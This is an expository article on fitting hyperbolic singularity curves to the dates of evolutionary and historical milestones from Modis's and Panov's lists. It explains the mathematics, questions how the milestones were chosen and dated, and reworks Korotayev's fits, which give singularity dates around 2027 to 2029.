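# Fitting singularity curves to the dates of technological milestones

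## What a blow-up curve is and why it is fitted to history

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which technology changes so fast that human life cannot continue as before. The word has had this sense since at least 1958, when Stanislaw Ulam, in a tribute to his fellow mathematician John von Neumann, recalled a conversation about the quickening pace of technology, which made history seem to be "approaching some essential singularity". Many arguments for such a point concern machines that design better machines, but another uses only a list of dates. The list contains the great turning points of evolution and history (the origin of life, the first stone tools, farming, printing, the computer), and the gaps between them shrink from billions of years at the start to decades at the end. A smooth curve fitted to the pace of these events goes to infinity at a definite date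 near our own. Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, got 2029 from one published list and 2027 from another.

A milestone is an event that a list-maker counts as a major turning point. The milestone rate is one divided by the number of years from one milestone to the next, so a gap of 200 years means a rate of 0.005 milestones a year. A blow-up curve is a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, called its singularity date, or t*.

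To see where the date comes from, suppose that milestones fell in 1600, 1800, 1900, 1950 and 1975. The gaps are 200, 100, 50 and 25 years, each half as long as the one before. If the halving continues, the next milestones come in 1987, 1993 and 1996, and all later ones come before 2000, because 200 + 100 + 50 + 25 and so on never adds up to more than 400. At each milestone, the gap to the next is half of the time left until 2000. The milestone rate is therefore 2 divided by the years left, which grows without limit as 2000 approaches.

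Shrinking gaps between milestones point to a date only if they shrink fast enough. Gaps of 200, 100, 67, 50 and 40 years (200 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5) shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. A hundred such milestones take about 1,040 years and a million take about 2,880, and there is no year by which all of them have happened. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on AI systems that speed up their own development, places the border at repeated steps where the nth takes 1/n years. Infinitely many of those steps take forever, but they would fit into a finite time if the nth took 1/n^1.01 years. Finding out whether the gaps in a list of milestones shrink fast enough requires fitting a curve.

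In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a blow-up curve to world population and got a singularity date in November 2026. The physicist Theodore Modis published a list of milestones in 2002 and a version with 27 dates in 2003. Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow who did not know of Modis's work, published a shorter list in 2004 and 2005. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil replotted Modis's milestones and brought the idea to a wide public. In 2018, Korotayev fitted the same type of curve to Modis's and Panov's lists.

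### Exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. The amount added per year is proportional to the amount already there:

dy/dt = k·y, with the solution y = y0·e^(kt)

Here y0 is the starting value and k is the proportional growth rate. At 1% a year, the quantity doubles about every 69 years for as long as the law holds. It eventually passes any given level, but it is finite at every date.

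In double-exponential growth the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps falling. Kurzweil finds this pattern in computing. In Edge's *THE INTELLIGENT UNIVERSE* he says the computing power that a given sum buys doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it and in less than a year by the time of the piece. Growth of this kind soon produces extremely large numbers, but they are always finite.

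Hyperbolic growth is the simplest blow-up curve:

y = C/(t* - t)

In the formula y = C/(t* - t), C is a constant and t* - t is the time left before the blow-up. y doubles whenever the time left halves. With 100 years to go, the first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5. The full series adds up to 100 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into the century. The first ten are over after about 99.9 years, when y is 1,024 times its starting value.

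The table below starts each curve at 1 and lets each of them double in the first 50 years.

| Years from the start | Exponential (doubles every 50 years) | Double exponential (growth rate doubles every 50 years) | Hyperbolic (t* at year 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 90 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 99 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 100 |
| 99.9 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 1,000 |
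| 100 | 4 | 8 | infinite |
| 200 | 16 | 32,768 | no value |

At year 75 the double exponential and the hyperbola differ by only about 10%. Someone whose data stopped there and had measurement errors of 20% could not tell which curve the data followed. Nearly all of the difference between the curves appears in the last quarter of the period.

### Which growth laws reach infinity

The hyperbola follows from a rule only slightly different from the exponential one. Let the yearly increase be proportional to the square of the quantity:

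dy/dt = y²/C

Dividing by y² and multiplying by dt gives dy/y² = dt/C. Integrating both sides gives -1/y = t/C + a constant. Writing that constant as -t*/C gives 1/y = (t* - t)/C, so y = C/(t* - t).

In the second-to-last step, 1/y falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t*, with no infinity involved. When y is the milestone rate, 1/y is the gap to the next milestone, so hyperbolic growth of the rate is the same as a gap that shrinks by a fixed amount each year until it reaches zero. The proportional growth rate, (dy/dt)/y, is 1/(t* - t) whatever the value of C, so it is 1% a year with a century left and 10% a year with a decade left.

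Squaring is not essential. Take any power p:

dy/dt = k·y^p

With p = 0 the quantity grows in a straight line, with p = 1/2 it grows as the square of time, and with p = 1 it is exponential. Every p above 1 gives a blow-up. The same integration as before leads to y0^(1-p) - y^(1-p) = (p - 1)·k·(t - t0), where t0 is the starting date. As y grows without limit, the second term on the left shrinks to zero, and what remains is the formula for the date:

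t* = t0 + 1/((p - 1)·k·y0^(p-1))

k·y0^(p-1) is the proportional growth rate at the start, so the waiting time is 1 divided by the product of (p - 1) and that rate. If the starting rate is 1% a year, the wait is 100 years if p is 2, 200 years if p is 1.5, 1,000 years if p is 1.1 and 10,000 years if p is 1.01. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) worked through the same family in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* and noted that an exponent closer to 1 delays the singularity but does not remove it unless the exponent reaches exactly 1.

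Growth laws need not be powers, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a test for any law of the form dy/dt = f(y). Each small gain dy takes dy/f(y) years, so the time needed to climb from y0 to infinity is

t* - t0 = ∫ dy/f(y), taken from y0 to infinity

There is a singularity date if and only if the integral is finite. The law f(y) = y·log(y) grows faster than the exponential law, but its integral is still infinite, and it gives a double exponential. Squaring the logarithm makes the integral finite. Moravec had found nearly the same boundary by trial and error with an algebra program.

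The border depends on what f does for arbitrarily large y, which nobody has observed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continued, the quantity would grow as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date even though the growth looks explosive. The paper concludes that no finite stretch of measurements can confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the form of the law. Anyone who fits C/(t* - t) to a list of milestones has already made such an assumption, and the fit determines only C and t*.

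An old objection to using such curves is that nothing real becomes infinite. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reports that the economists Hakenes and Irmen argued this way about knowledge. They ruled out every p above 1 because it would mean infinite knowledge in finite time, and every p below 1 because it would make knowledge start from zero at a finite date in the past, which left only the exponential. Sandberg thinks this standard is too strict for a model. Newton's law of gravity also contains an infinity, at zero distance, and physicists take it as a sign of where the law stops applying. Sandberg also collects nine meanings of "technological singularity", and thinks few people, if any, find the one that involves literally infinite progress plausible. His reply seems right, since a hyperbola can describe a long stretch of history well and then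 fail some time before t*. But that means even a very good fit to the past is weak evidence about the last years before t*, which are the years a forecaster cares about.

### Log-log plots, residuals and R²

The time spans in a milestone list vary so much that an ordinary graph is nearly useless for showing them. Kurzweil printed one version of his chart with an ordinary time axis, and almost every event after the first few is squeezed against the edge. A logarithmic axis solves this because each equal step along it multiplies the time by the same amount, as in 10, 100 and 1,000 years.

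When only the vertical axis is logarithmic, exponential growth is a straight line and hyperbolic growth bends upwards. When both axes are logarithmic, the graph is a log-log plot. If its horizontal axis counts the years left until t*, the hyperbola becomes

log y = log C - log(t* - t)

which is a straight line with a slope of -1. With ten times fewer years left, the rate is ten times higher. An exponential on the same plot is almost flat near t* and plunges further back. Straightness on a log-log plot is therefore the visual argument for the hyperbola, and a good part of its appeal, since a single line with two constants appears to cover everything from the first cells to the transistor. Kurzweil plots the gap instead of the rate and counts years before the present instead of years before t*, and he calls the result a "reasonably straight line".

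A residual is the difference between a data point and the fitted curve. For milestones, it makes sense to measure residuals in natural logarithms, so that an error of a factor of two counts the same a billion years ago as a century ago. If the curve gives one milestone per 100 years where the list has a gap of 150 years, the residual is ln(100/150), about -0.41. An error of a factor of two gives a residual of about 0.69 or -0.69, and a residual of 0.1 is an error of roughly 10%.

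R² condenses all the residuals into one number. It is calculated by dividing the sum of the squared residuals by the sum of the squared differences between the data points and their average, then subtracting the result from 1. A curve that passes through every point has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than a flat line at the average has an R² of 0.

It is easy to read too much into R² when the data cover a huge range, because the total sum of squares is then enormous. For example, milestone rates might be spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a range of a hundred million to one, with a curve that typically misses them by a factor of two. The variance of their natural logarithms is then about 28, the average squared residual is 0.48, and R² is 0.98. That would be a very high R² in most of social science, but here it is compatible with gaps between milestones that are routinely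 half or double what the curve gives.

### Kurzweil's exponential

Kurzweil's log-log chart shows a straight line, which is how a hyperbola appears on such axes, but he describes the acceleration as exponential. Korotayev finds this baffling, since an exponential function has no singularity. A few pages after the chart, Kurzweil himself correctly explains the mathematical term with the curve y = 1/x. Commentators repeat the confusion. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) derives the name "Singularity" from a function that goes to infinity and, in the same paragraph, calls Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns an exponential trend.

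Kurzweil writes that growth rates "will still be finite", though so extreme that they look vertical to unenhanced humans. He holds that the rate of paradigm shifts, his term for changes of basic technical approach, doubles every decade. If the rate was one shift per decade in 2000, then in the year 1000 it was one shift every 10^31 years, which is vastly longer than the age of the universe. Doubling every decade can therefore describe the recent past, but it cannot account for the whole chart. On a hyperbola, each doubling takes half the time left before t*, so it takes a decade only when t* is 20 years away.

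A hyperbola has a blow-up date, t*, that one can calculate from the milestones alone. Because an exponential never blows up, a forecaster who believes the growth is exponential has to take a date from somewhere else, such as the year in which some chosen level of machine intelligence arrives.

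## Choosing and dating the milestones

Modis drew up his first list of milestones in a brainstorming session with colleagues. A growth curve fitted the list's 20 entries well, but critics objected that the choice of events could be biased. For *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) therefore collected other people's lists.

### How Modis built his list

Modis ended up with thirteen lists, one of them his own. The others include Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar (which shrinks the history of the universe to a single year), timelines from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, several lists of human ancestors, and a list that the biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer wrote for him. Only Boyer and Modis set out to name the 25 most significant milestones in the evolution of the universe. The other authors mostly wanted to place events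 in time, but Modis treats the events they listed as their choices of the most significant milestones. For some lists, including Boyer's, he supplied the dates himself.

Modis added his own list partly because he needed dates for the twentieth century, which only Sagan among the other twelve had covered. Modis also suspected that Sagan had chosen events to fill successive days and seconds of his calendar, which compresses 15 billion years into one year. On that scale, a day stands for 41 million years and a second for 475 years. Sagan lists an event about every 41 million years between 570 million and 41 million years ago, and about every 475 years over the last 4,800 years.

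The thirteen lists gave 302 dates. Modis sorted them into logarithmic time intervals, which get longer towards the past, and chose the intervals so that each contained one cluster of dates. He took the peak of each cluster as the date of one "canonical" milestone, which gave him 28 milestones. He says the intervals were not arbitrary, because ordinary graphs of the same dates had made the choice obvious. But if each interval is longer than the next by a fixed factor and holds one milestone, the milestones will tend to lie a fixed factor apart, as they do on a hyperbola. Some of the regularity in the final list may therefore come from the sorting.

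Modis used one standard deviation of a cluster's entries around their peak as the error on its date. The entries scatter partly because authors date the same event differently and partly because different events fall into the same cluster. Clusters with only one entry, including those of the last 100 years, have no scatter, so Modis guessed their errors by using the average error of the other clusters.

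### The equal-importance assumption

A milestone rate counts every milestone as one, so it makes sense only if the milestones matter about equally. Modis defines the importance of a milestone like this:

importance = complexity added × years until the next milestone

If all milestones are equally important, the complexity that each one adds is proportional to the milestone rate. Modis's complexity figures therefore reflect only the gaps between dates, not any measurement of complexity.

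Modis argues that very important milestones must be comparable in importance, because their average importance is large and the spread around it is relatively small. He also invokes Pareto's rule, under which 20% of the milestones account for 80% of the complexity. But Pareto's rule describes quantities such as wealth, where the few largest cases differ enormously, so it counts against the milestones being equally important. Modis concedes that his error bars leave out the error from assuming equal importance.

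The definition also makes an event's importance depend on what comes after it. Modis (2025), *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, adds AI as a milestone in 2023, ten years before the date his earlier curve had given for the next milestone. In his formula, the earlier date increases the complexity added by the 1995 Internet milestone by about a third.

### The 27 dates

The table lists the 27 dates that Kurzweil plotted and that Korotayev reprints from Modis's 2003 article. It leaves out the Big Bang, the first of the original 28. Years are counted back from 2000, so "225 years ago" means 1775.

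| No. | Milestone | Years before 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Milky Way, first stars | 10 billion |
| 2 | Solar system, Earth, origin of life | 4 billion |
| 3 | Cells with nuclei, sex, atmospheric oxygen | 2 billion |
| 4 | Multicellular life | 1 billion |
| 5 | Cambrian explosion, land plants, insects, reptiles | 430 million |
| 6 | First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 210 million |
| 7 | First flowering plants | 139 million |
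| 8 | Asteroid collision, first primates | 54.6 million |
| 9 | First hominids | 28.5 million |
| 10 | First orangutan | 16.5 million |
| 11 | Humans and chimpanzees diverge | 5.1 million |
| 12 | First stone tools, *Homo erectus* | 2.2 million |
| 13 | *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 |
| 14 | Domestication of fire | 325,000 |
| 15 | Differentiation of human DNA types | 200,000 |
| 16 | "Modern humans", earliest burials | 105,700 |
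| 17 | Rock art, protowriting | 35,800 |
| 18 | Techniques for starting fire | 19,200 |
| 19 | Agriculture | 11,000 |
| 20 | Wheel, writing, early empires | 4,907 |
| 21 | Democracy, Greek city states, Buddha | 2,437 |
| 22 | Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 |
| 23 | Printing, New World, scientific method | 539 |
| 24 | Steam engine, French and American revolutions | 225 |
| 25 | Modern physics, electricity, automobile | 100 |
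| 26 | DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 |
| 27 | Internet, human genome sequenced | 5 |

Korotayev cannot make sense of three of Modis's dates, 4,907, 2,437 and 539 years before 2000, and suspects that Modis worked them out a few years earlier and never adjusted them. Averaging may be a simpler explanation, since Modis's own list has the same events at 5,000, 2,500 and 500 years ago, and averaging these with other people's dates would produce odd figures. Averaging certainly shifted the date of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. It struck about 66 million years ago but shares a cluster with later events, and Modis warns in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that its date looks too recent.

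The 2003 article dates agriculture to 19,200 years ago, which Korotayev calls a misprint and corrects to 11,000. But *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) still dates agriculture to 19,200 years ago and techniques for starting fire to 11,000. The older date for agriculture probably comes from Sagan, who dates farming to 19,000 years ago. The two events only trade places, so the gaps between milestones stay the same.

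The last entry, "Internet/human genome sequenced", is dated 5 years ago, which is 1995. This date fits the Internet better than the human genome, because geneticists announced the first draft of the genome in 2000. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) gives the same numbers as years before 2020. Taken literally, that puts the Internet in 2015 and the structure of DNA in 1970. The shift doesn't change the gaps between milestones, but it moves any singularity date calculated from the list 20 years later.

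### Panov's list

Panov collected what he calls "biospheric revolutions", in which one form of life or society gives way to another. He numbers the origin of life as zero. In the first revolution, oxygen from cyanobacteria poisoned oxygen-avoiding microbes. Panov often gives a range of dates, and Korotayev then uses the midpoint.

| No. | Revolution | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Origin of life | 4 billion years ago |
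| 1 | Oxygen crisis | 1.5 billion years ago |
| 2 | Cambrian explosion | 590–510 million years ago |
| 3 | Reptiles become dominant on land | 235 million years ago |
| 4 | Mammals replace dinosaurs | 66 million years ago |
| 5 | Many new kinds of apes | 25–20 million years ago |
| 6 | First hominids | 4.4 million years ago |
| 7 | First stone tools | 2.0–1.6 million years ago |
| 8 | Fire, *Homo erectus* | 700,000–600,000 years ago |
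| 9 | Standardised stone tools | 400,000 years ago |
| 10 | Neanderthal culture, burials | 150,000–100,000 years ago |
| 11 | Advanced hunting tools, widespread art | 40,000 years ago |
| 12 | Farming | 12,000–9,000 years ago |
| 13 | Cities, states, writing | 4000–3000 BCE |
| 14 | Iron Age empires, Socrates, Buddha | 800–500 BCE |
| 15 | Start of the Middle Ages | 400–630 CE |
| 16 | Printing, first industrial revolution | 1450–1550 |
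| 17 | Steam and electricity | 1830–1840 |
| 18 | Information revolution | 1950 |
| 19 | Collapse of the Communist bloc, global information networks | 1991 |

Modis used none of the sources behind Panov's Russian publication. Korotayev counts 30 works behind Panov's list: 18 by Russian scientists, nine Russian translations of Western books and articles, and three publications in English. Modis used only works in English. For an English version later in 2005, Panov added articles from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which Modis had also used, so Korotayev worked with the Russian version.

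Only the origin of life has practically the same name and date in Modis's and Panov's lists. Both lists also have a milestone in 1950, but Modis's is about DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, while Panov's is the point at which most people in industrial countries work with information or in services. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and Korotayev finds the correspondence between them very weak. The dates do match poorly, but the events are closer than he suggests, since both lists include the end of the dinosaurs, the first stone tools and the use of fire. Modis dates the use of fire to 325,000 years ago, and Panov puts it about twice as far back.

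### Kurzweil's fifteen lists

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil charts his countdown to the singularity in four ways. One chart combines 15 lists of key events on a log-log plot, including lists from Sagan, Boyer, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The points scatter, but they follow the same falling line. If the lists had reached Kurzweil separately, this would be good evidence that the pattern does not come from one person's choice of events.

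The four lists just named are among the thirteen that Modis had collected, and the appendices to his 2002 article contain a fourteenth, by Richard Coren. According to Modis, all four of Kurzweil's charts show the data behind Modis's milestones in different ways. Korotayev could trace only the chart headed "Canonical Milestones", for which Kurzweil names Modis as the source. He found the origin of the first log-log chart "entirely obscure" and left it out of his analysis, although its series looked a little more convincing to him. A reader can therefore check the 27 canonical dates and the lists in Modis's appendices, but cannot reconstruct every point that Kurzweil plotted.

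### How other choices change the gaps

Anyone who makes such a list has to decide what counts as one event. Coren's 1998 book lists 13 "critical transitions" from the Big Bang to the computer. He goes straight from printing in 1445 to digital electronics in 1945, a gap of 500 years. Modis puts the Industrial Revolution and modern physics in between, which gives him gaps of 314, 125 and 50 years over nearly the same period. His own contribution to the thirteen lists also included gunpowder, 675 years ago, but the pooled list omits it. Adding it would split the 901 years between the fall of Rome and the Renaissance into gaps of 765 and 136 years, and the next gap, 314 years, would then be longer than the one before it.

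Merging milestones has the opposite effect. Modis dates the first hominids to 28.5 million years ago and the first orangutan to 16.5 million, while Panov has a single ape revolution at about 22.5 million. If Modis had merged his two, the gaps around them would have been 32 and 17 million years instead of 26, 12 and 11 million. Modis does a much larger merger at 430 million years ago, using one milestone for the Cambrian explosion and the first land plants, insects, amphibians and reptiles. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* list puts plants on land 420 million years ago, amphibians 370 million, insects 360 million and reptiles 340 million, which gives gaps of 50, 10 and 20 million years. Modis writes that such events arrived at a rather constant rate between about 800 million and 20 million years ago and were of roughly comparable importance. A list that kept them separate would show hardly any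 acceleration over that period.

Whether cosmic, biological and technical events belong in one series also matters. Modis's original first milestone is the Big Bang "and associated processes", and in his own list it includes quarks, protons and the first atoms. A physicist could reasonably count these separately. The gaps would then start at tiny fractions of a second and grow to hundreds of thousands of years, so the series would begin by slowing down. The astronomers John Barrow and Joseph Silk, whose list is one of the thirteen, have five cosmic events after the Big Bang. The gaps between them are 1.5, 1, 1 and 5 billion years, and another 5.2 billion years pass before the cloud that became the solar system.

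Modis replies that his fitted curves would change "only imperceptibly" if he dropped the first two of his 28 milestones, and not much if he dropped everything before humans. This is plausible because the shape of his curves depends mostly on the last few centuries. But his reply doesn't address the difficulty that comes from adding more cosmic events. Panov avoids this difficulty by starting with life on Earth.

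The date of a milestone can also be uncertain. Modis's sources put the use of fire anywhere between 230,000 and 1.3 million years ago. His canonical list puts it at 325,000 years ago, after *Homo sapiens*, and his 2025 version puts it at 700,000. If 700,000 replaced 325,000 in the table above, fire would come before *Homo sapiens*, and the three gaps after the first stone tools would no longer shrink steadily. They would change from 1,645,000, 230,000 and 125,000 years to 1,500,000, 145,000 and 355,000.

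Even in recorded history, some events last so long that the gap between one and the next depends largely on which dates are chosen. Panov's Middle Ages begin between 400 and 630 CE and his modern period between 1450 and 1550, so the gap between them can be anything from 820 to 1,150 years. He dates the industrial revolution of steam and electricity to about 1835, while Modis dates the steam engine to 1775. Using Modis's date in Panov's list would lengthen the gap to 1950 by half, from 115 years to 175, whereas a 60-year change would make no visible difference in the Stone Age. The gap between 1950 and the Internet would shrink from 45 years to 19 if the Internet were dated to 1969, when its predecessor, the ARPANET, carried its first message.

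### The argument from independent compilers

Korotayev had "serious doubts" when he first saw the work of Modis and Panov, and he still has many complaints about their choice of events and their dates. He changed his mind because he got nearly the same hyperbola from both lists, which Modis and Panov told him they had compiled independently. Panov read Modis's article only in 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him. Neither man had fitted that curve to his own list. Korotayev concludes that the acceleration is real.

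The similarity between Modis's and Panov's lists is visible without fitting a curve. From the origin of life to 1950, Modis's list has 24 steps and Panov's has 18. The time left until 2000 shrinks at each step by an average factor of 2.1 for Modis and 2.7 for Panov, and in both lists this continues from billions of years down to decades. Two compilers picking events at random from all of history would not have produced this pattern, so Korotayev is right that it needs an explanation.

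Even independent sources can divide up the past in the same way. Russian and Western geologists use the same geological eras, bounded by the same mass extinctions, and historians in both places learned to separate antiquity, the Middle Ages and the modern period. Both lists follow these divisions. If scholars everywhere divide recent times more finely than remote ones, two people compiling lists independently will end up with similar gaps between milestones. The agreement between Modis and Panov is therefore good evidence against a personal quirk of either, but it doesn't rule out a habit that both share with their sources.

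Neither compiler has a clear rule for leaving events out, though one would help. Panov's list includes the collapse of the Communist bloc and gives it the same weight as the origin of life, while neither list includes the Black Death or the abolition of slavery. Modis comes closest to a rule in 2025, when he calls an event "major" if it appears at least twice in his data, a test that 56 of 128 entries pass. But the test measures how often his sources mention an event, and one of his four main sources is a list of 25 milestones that ChatGPT generated and he checked and edited. A language model learns from existing texts, so its list is hardly an independent source. Modis also wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates in the sciences, and the paper credits two of them and two other scientists with one or two additions each.

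Without a rule, it is also unclear when the next milestone has arrived. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, which grew out of a 2021 talk, Modis wrote that there had been no milestone for 25 years and took this as evidence against an approaching singularity. In the 2025 paper, he counts AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet. The gap that began in 1995 therefore ended after 28 years, making it shorter than the previous gap of 45 years.

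## Turning dates into a rate and fitting the curve

The Modis list has 27 dates but only 26 gaps, since no milestone follows the Internet (1995). The 1995 date only marks the end of the gap that began in 1950.

Kurzweil plotted these gaps, whereas Panov inverted them and plotted the milestone rate. He showed the graph at a seminar of the State Astronomic Institute in Moscow in November 2003. Korotayev thinks inverting the gaps made the acceleration easier to see and allowed a rigorous calculation of the singularity date. A rising rate is easier to read than a shrinking gap, but the inversion doesn't change the calculation. The logarithm of 1/gap is the logarithm of the gap with its sign changed, so on a logarithmic axis the two graphs are mirror images, and a straight line fits both equally well.

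The starting point for counting the years affects the calculation. Unlike Kurzweil, Korotayev counts back from t*, which is unknown at the outset, so he has to find it as part of the fit.

### The fit, step by step

The procedure goes like this:

1. Calculate the gap between each milestone and the next.
2. Divide 1 by the gap to get the milestone rate.
3. Pick a trial t* and work out how many years were left until then when the gap began.
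4. Plot the logarithm of the rate against the logarithm of the years left, and draw the straight line that makes the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible.
5. Write down that sum, pick another t* and start again from step 3. The t* with the smallest sum is the singularity date.

Korotayev also lets the slope of the line vary. His curve is

y = C/(t* - t)^β

where the exponent β is the slope with its sign changed. With β = 1 the curve is a hyperbola.

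The arithmetic is easiest to follow with β fixed at 1 and a trial t* of 2029. Modis dates the steam engine to 225 years before 2000 and modern physics to 100 years before 2000. The gap of 125 years gives a rate of 1/125, or 0.008 milestones a year. The gap began in 1775, 254 years before 2029. On a hyperbola, the rate multiplied by the years left always equals C. For the steam engine, this is 0.008 × 254, or 2.03.

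The table does the same for three other gaps. Its last two columns compare each gap with the fitted curve.

| From one milestone to the next | Gap in years | Rate per year | Years left until 2029 | Rate × years left | Gap on the fitted curve | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mammals to flowering plants | 71 million | 0.000000014 | 210 million | 2.96 | 106 million | 0.41 |
| Agriculture to wheel and writing | 6,093 | 0.000164 | 11,029 | 1.81 | 5,592 | -0.09 |
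| Steam engine to modern physics | 125 | 0.008 | 254 | 2.03 | 129 | 0.03 |
| DNA structure to Internet | 45 | 0.022 | 79 | 1.76 | 40 | -0.12 |

If the milestones lay exactly on a hyperbola ending in 2029, the product would be the same in every row. Across the 26 gaps, it ranges from 1.34, for the long gap between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens*, to 2.96, for the short gap after the first mammals. With β fixed at 1, the least-squares line has C equal to the geometric mean of the 26 products, which is 1.97.

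The next step is to find t* by trying different dates, each of which changes the years left, C and the residuals. With β still fixed at 1, the sum of the squared residuals is 1.034 for 2010, 0.956 for 2027 and 1.056 for 2050, with a minimum at about 2027. The sum changes slowly because t* noticeably affects only the most recent milestones. Moving t* from 2010 to 2050 raises the years left in 1950 from 60 to 100, but adds just 40 years to the 210 million left at the time of the first mammals. The long early part of the list helps to fix the slope of the line but gives almost no direct information about t*.

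### Korotayev's two fits

Korotayev ran this regression on both lists, with β as a free parameter. The web version of his 2018 article is missing its equations, but they are also in his slides, Korotayev (2017), *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*.

| | Modis list | Panov list |
|---|---|---|
| Constant C | 2.054 | 1.886 |
| Exponent β | 1.003 | 1.01 |
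| Singularity date t* | 2029 | 2027 |
| R² | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |

The two dates are only two years apart, but Korotayev was more impressed that β was so close to 1 in both fits, since the method doesn't require it.

A recalculation from Modis's 27 dates gives nearly the same result. With t* at 2029 and β free, β is 1.004 and C is 2.07. Fixing β at 1 changes C to 1.97 but leaves R² the same to four decimals, at 0.9989. If t* is also free, the sum of squares is smallest at 2031 instead of 2029, but the sums for the two years differ by less than 0.1%, and Korotayev may have entered some of the dates slightly differently.

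Korotayev calls an R² of 0.9989 a near-perfect fit, but R² is usually high when the data cover such a huge range. The typical residual in the Modis fit is 0.19, so a gap usually differs from the curve by about a fifth, which is still close for dates this rough.

After the regression, Korotayev rounds both exponents to 1 and keeps the constants, which gives him these two formulas:

y = 2.054/(2029 - t) for the Modis list

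y = 1.886/(2027 - t) for the Panov list

Korotayev's rounding of β to 1 is reasonable, but he should then have fitted C again. Because 4 billion raised to the power 0.01 is 1.25, the original Panov fit, with its exponent of 1.01, needs a larger constant. With β fixed at exactly 1, the best constant is 1.67 instead of 1.886 for Panov's list, and 1.97 instead of 2.054 for Modis's. Korotayev's simplified curves are therefore about 13% and 4% too high on average. The difference hardly changes how the graphs look, but it affects how the constant should be interpreted.

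### Panov's own estimate

Panov had calculated a singularity date years before Korotayev, and he did it without using gaps or rates. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, assumes that the time left until t* shrinks by the same factor at every milestone. If r is that factor, n is the number of the milestone, t_n is its date and T is the time that was left at milestone zero, then

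t_n = t* - T/r^n

Moving t* to the other side and taking logarithms gives

log(t* - t_n) = log T - n·log r

On a graph of the logarithm of the time left against the milestone number, the points should therefore fall along a straight line that drops by log r at each step. Panov fitted r, t* and T together and found r = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15 years.

The fit does not need precise dates. Panov writes that any date on his list could move by up to 30% without harm. A shift of that size changes the natural logarithm of the time left by about 0.26, while each step along the line is 0.98. The graph also looks good partly just because the dates are in chronological order. The points must therefore fall from left to right, and they can depart from the line only in how far they drop each time.

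Korotayev's singularity date is 23 years later than Panov's, although they fitted nearly the same milestone dates. In Panov's fit, a milestone's position depends on its number, so an extra Stone Age event would shift every later point by a full step, whereas in Korotayev's fit it would only split one gap in two. Panov's result also depends on where the list begins. According to Korotayev, t* is 2004 for the whole list but 2064 for human history alone, starting in the Middle Palaeolithic.

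Other writers had proposed similar factors. In 1996, the economist Graeme Snooks proposed a factor of 3 for the acceleration of life, and the physicist Sergei Kapitza gave 2.5 to 3 for the 4 to 5 million years of human evolution. Panov finds it "funny" that his figure is so close to e, the base of natural logarithms, which is about 2.718. The two differ by 0.05, well within his error of 0.15, but 2.6 and 2.8 are also within that error, and his formula gives no reason to expect e in particular. According to Korotayev, Panov left open whether the resemblance means anything.

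Panov's English paper is mostly about the origin of life and mentions the singularity date only briefly. He extends his line one step into the past to estimate how long chemistry needed to produce the first living things. The first step on his list, from the origin of life to the oxygen crisis, took 2.5 billion years, so the step before it should have taken 2.67 times as long, or 6.7 billion years. Extending the fitted line directly gives 5.5 billion. But the evidence he cites leaves less than 0.2 billion years for this on Earth. Panov suggests that the chemistry began on older planets elsewhere in the Galaxy and that life reached the Earth through space. A more cautious explanation is that the rule does not apply before life began. Panov calls his proposal a hypothesis and warns that his equation describes the data without explaining them, so it can't support serious predictions about the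 far future or the very distant past.

### What the constant means

Panov's factor r also explains Korotayev's constant C. Suppose that x years are left at one milestone and x/r years at the next. The gap between them is

x - x/r = x·(1 - 1/r)

and the rate is 1 divided by that gap:

y = C/x, with C = 1/(1 - 1/r)

If r is 2, each milestone comes when half of the remaining time has passed, and C is 2. The Modis list gives very nearly this value. With 2029 as the singularity date, 254 years were left at the steam engine and 129 at the start of modern physics, a factor of 1.97. Since r = C/(C - 1), a C of 1.97 corresponds to an r of 2.03.

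A constant of 2 makes the curve easy to read. A later edition of Korotayev's article, *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, gives examples. Around 1829, two hundred years before the singularity date, the rate is one milestone per century. Two thousand years before the singularity date, it is one per millennium, and two billion years before, it is one per billion years.

For Panov's list, the refitted constant of 1.67 gives an r of 2.5, which agrees reasonably well with the 2.67 that Panov got by a different method. Korotayev's published constant of 1.886 would give 2.1, far outside Panov's margin of error, so the refitted constant is the better one to use. C changes slowly with r, so lists with similar constants can have quite different rates. Each milestone leaves 49% of the remaining time in a list with a C of 1.97, but 40% in a list with a C of 1.67. Korotayev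 nevertheless counts the closeness of the two lists' constants, which he rounds to 2.1 and 1.9, among the striking similarities between the lists.

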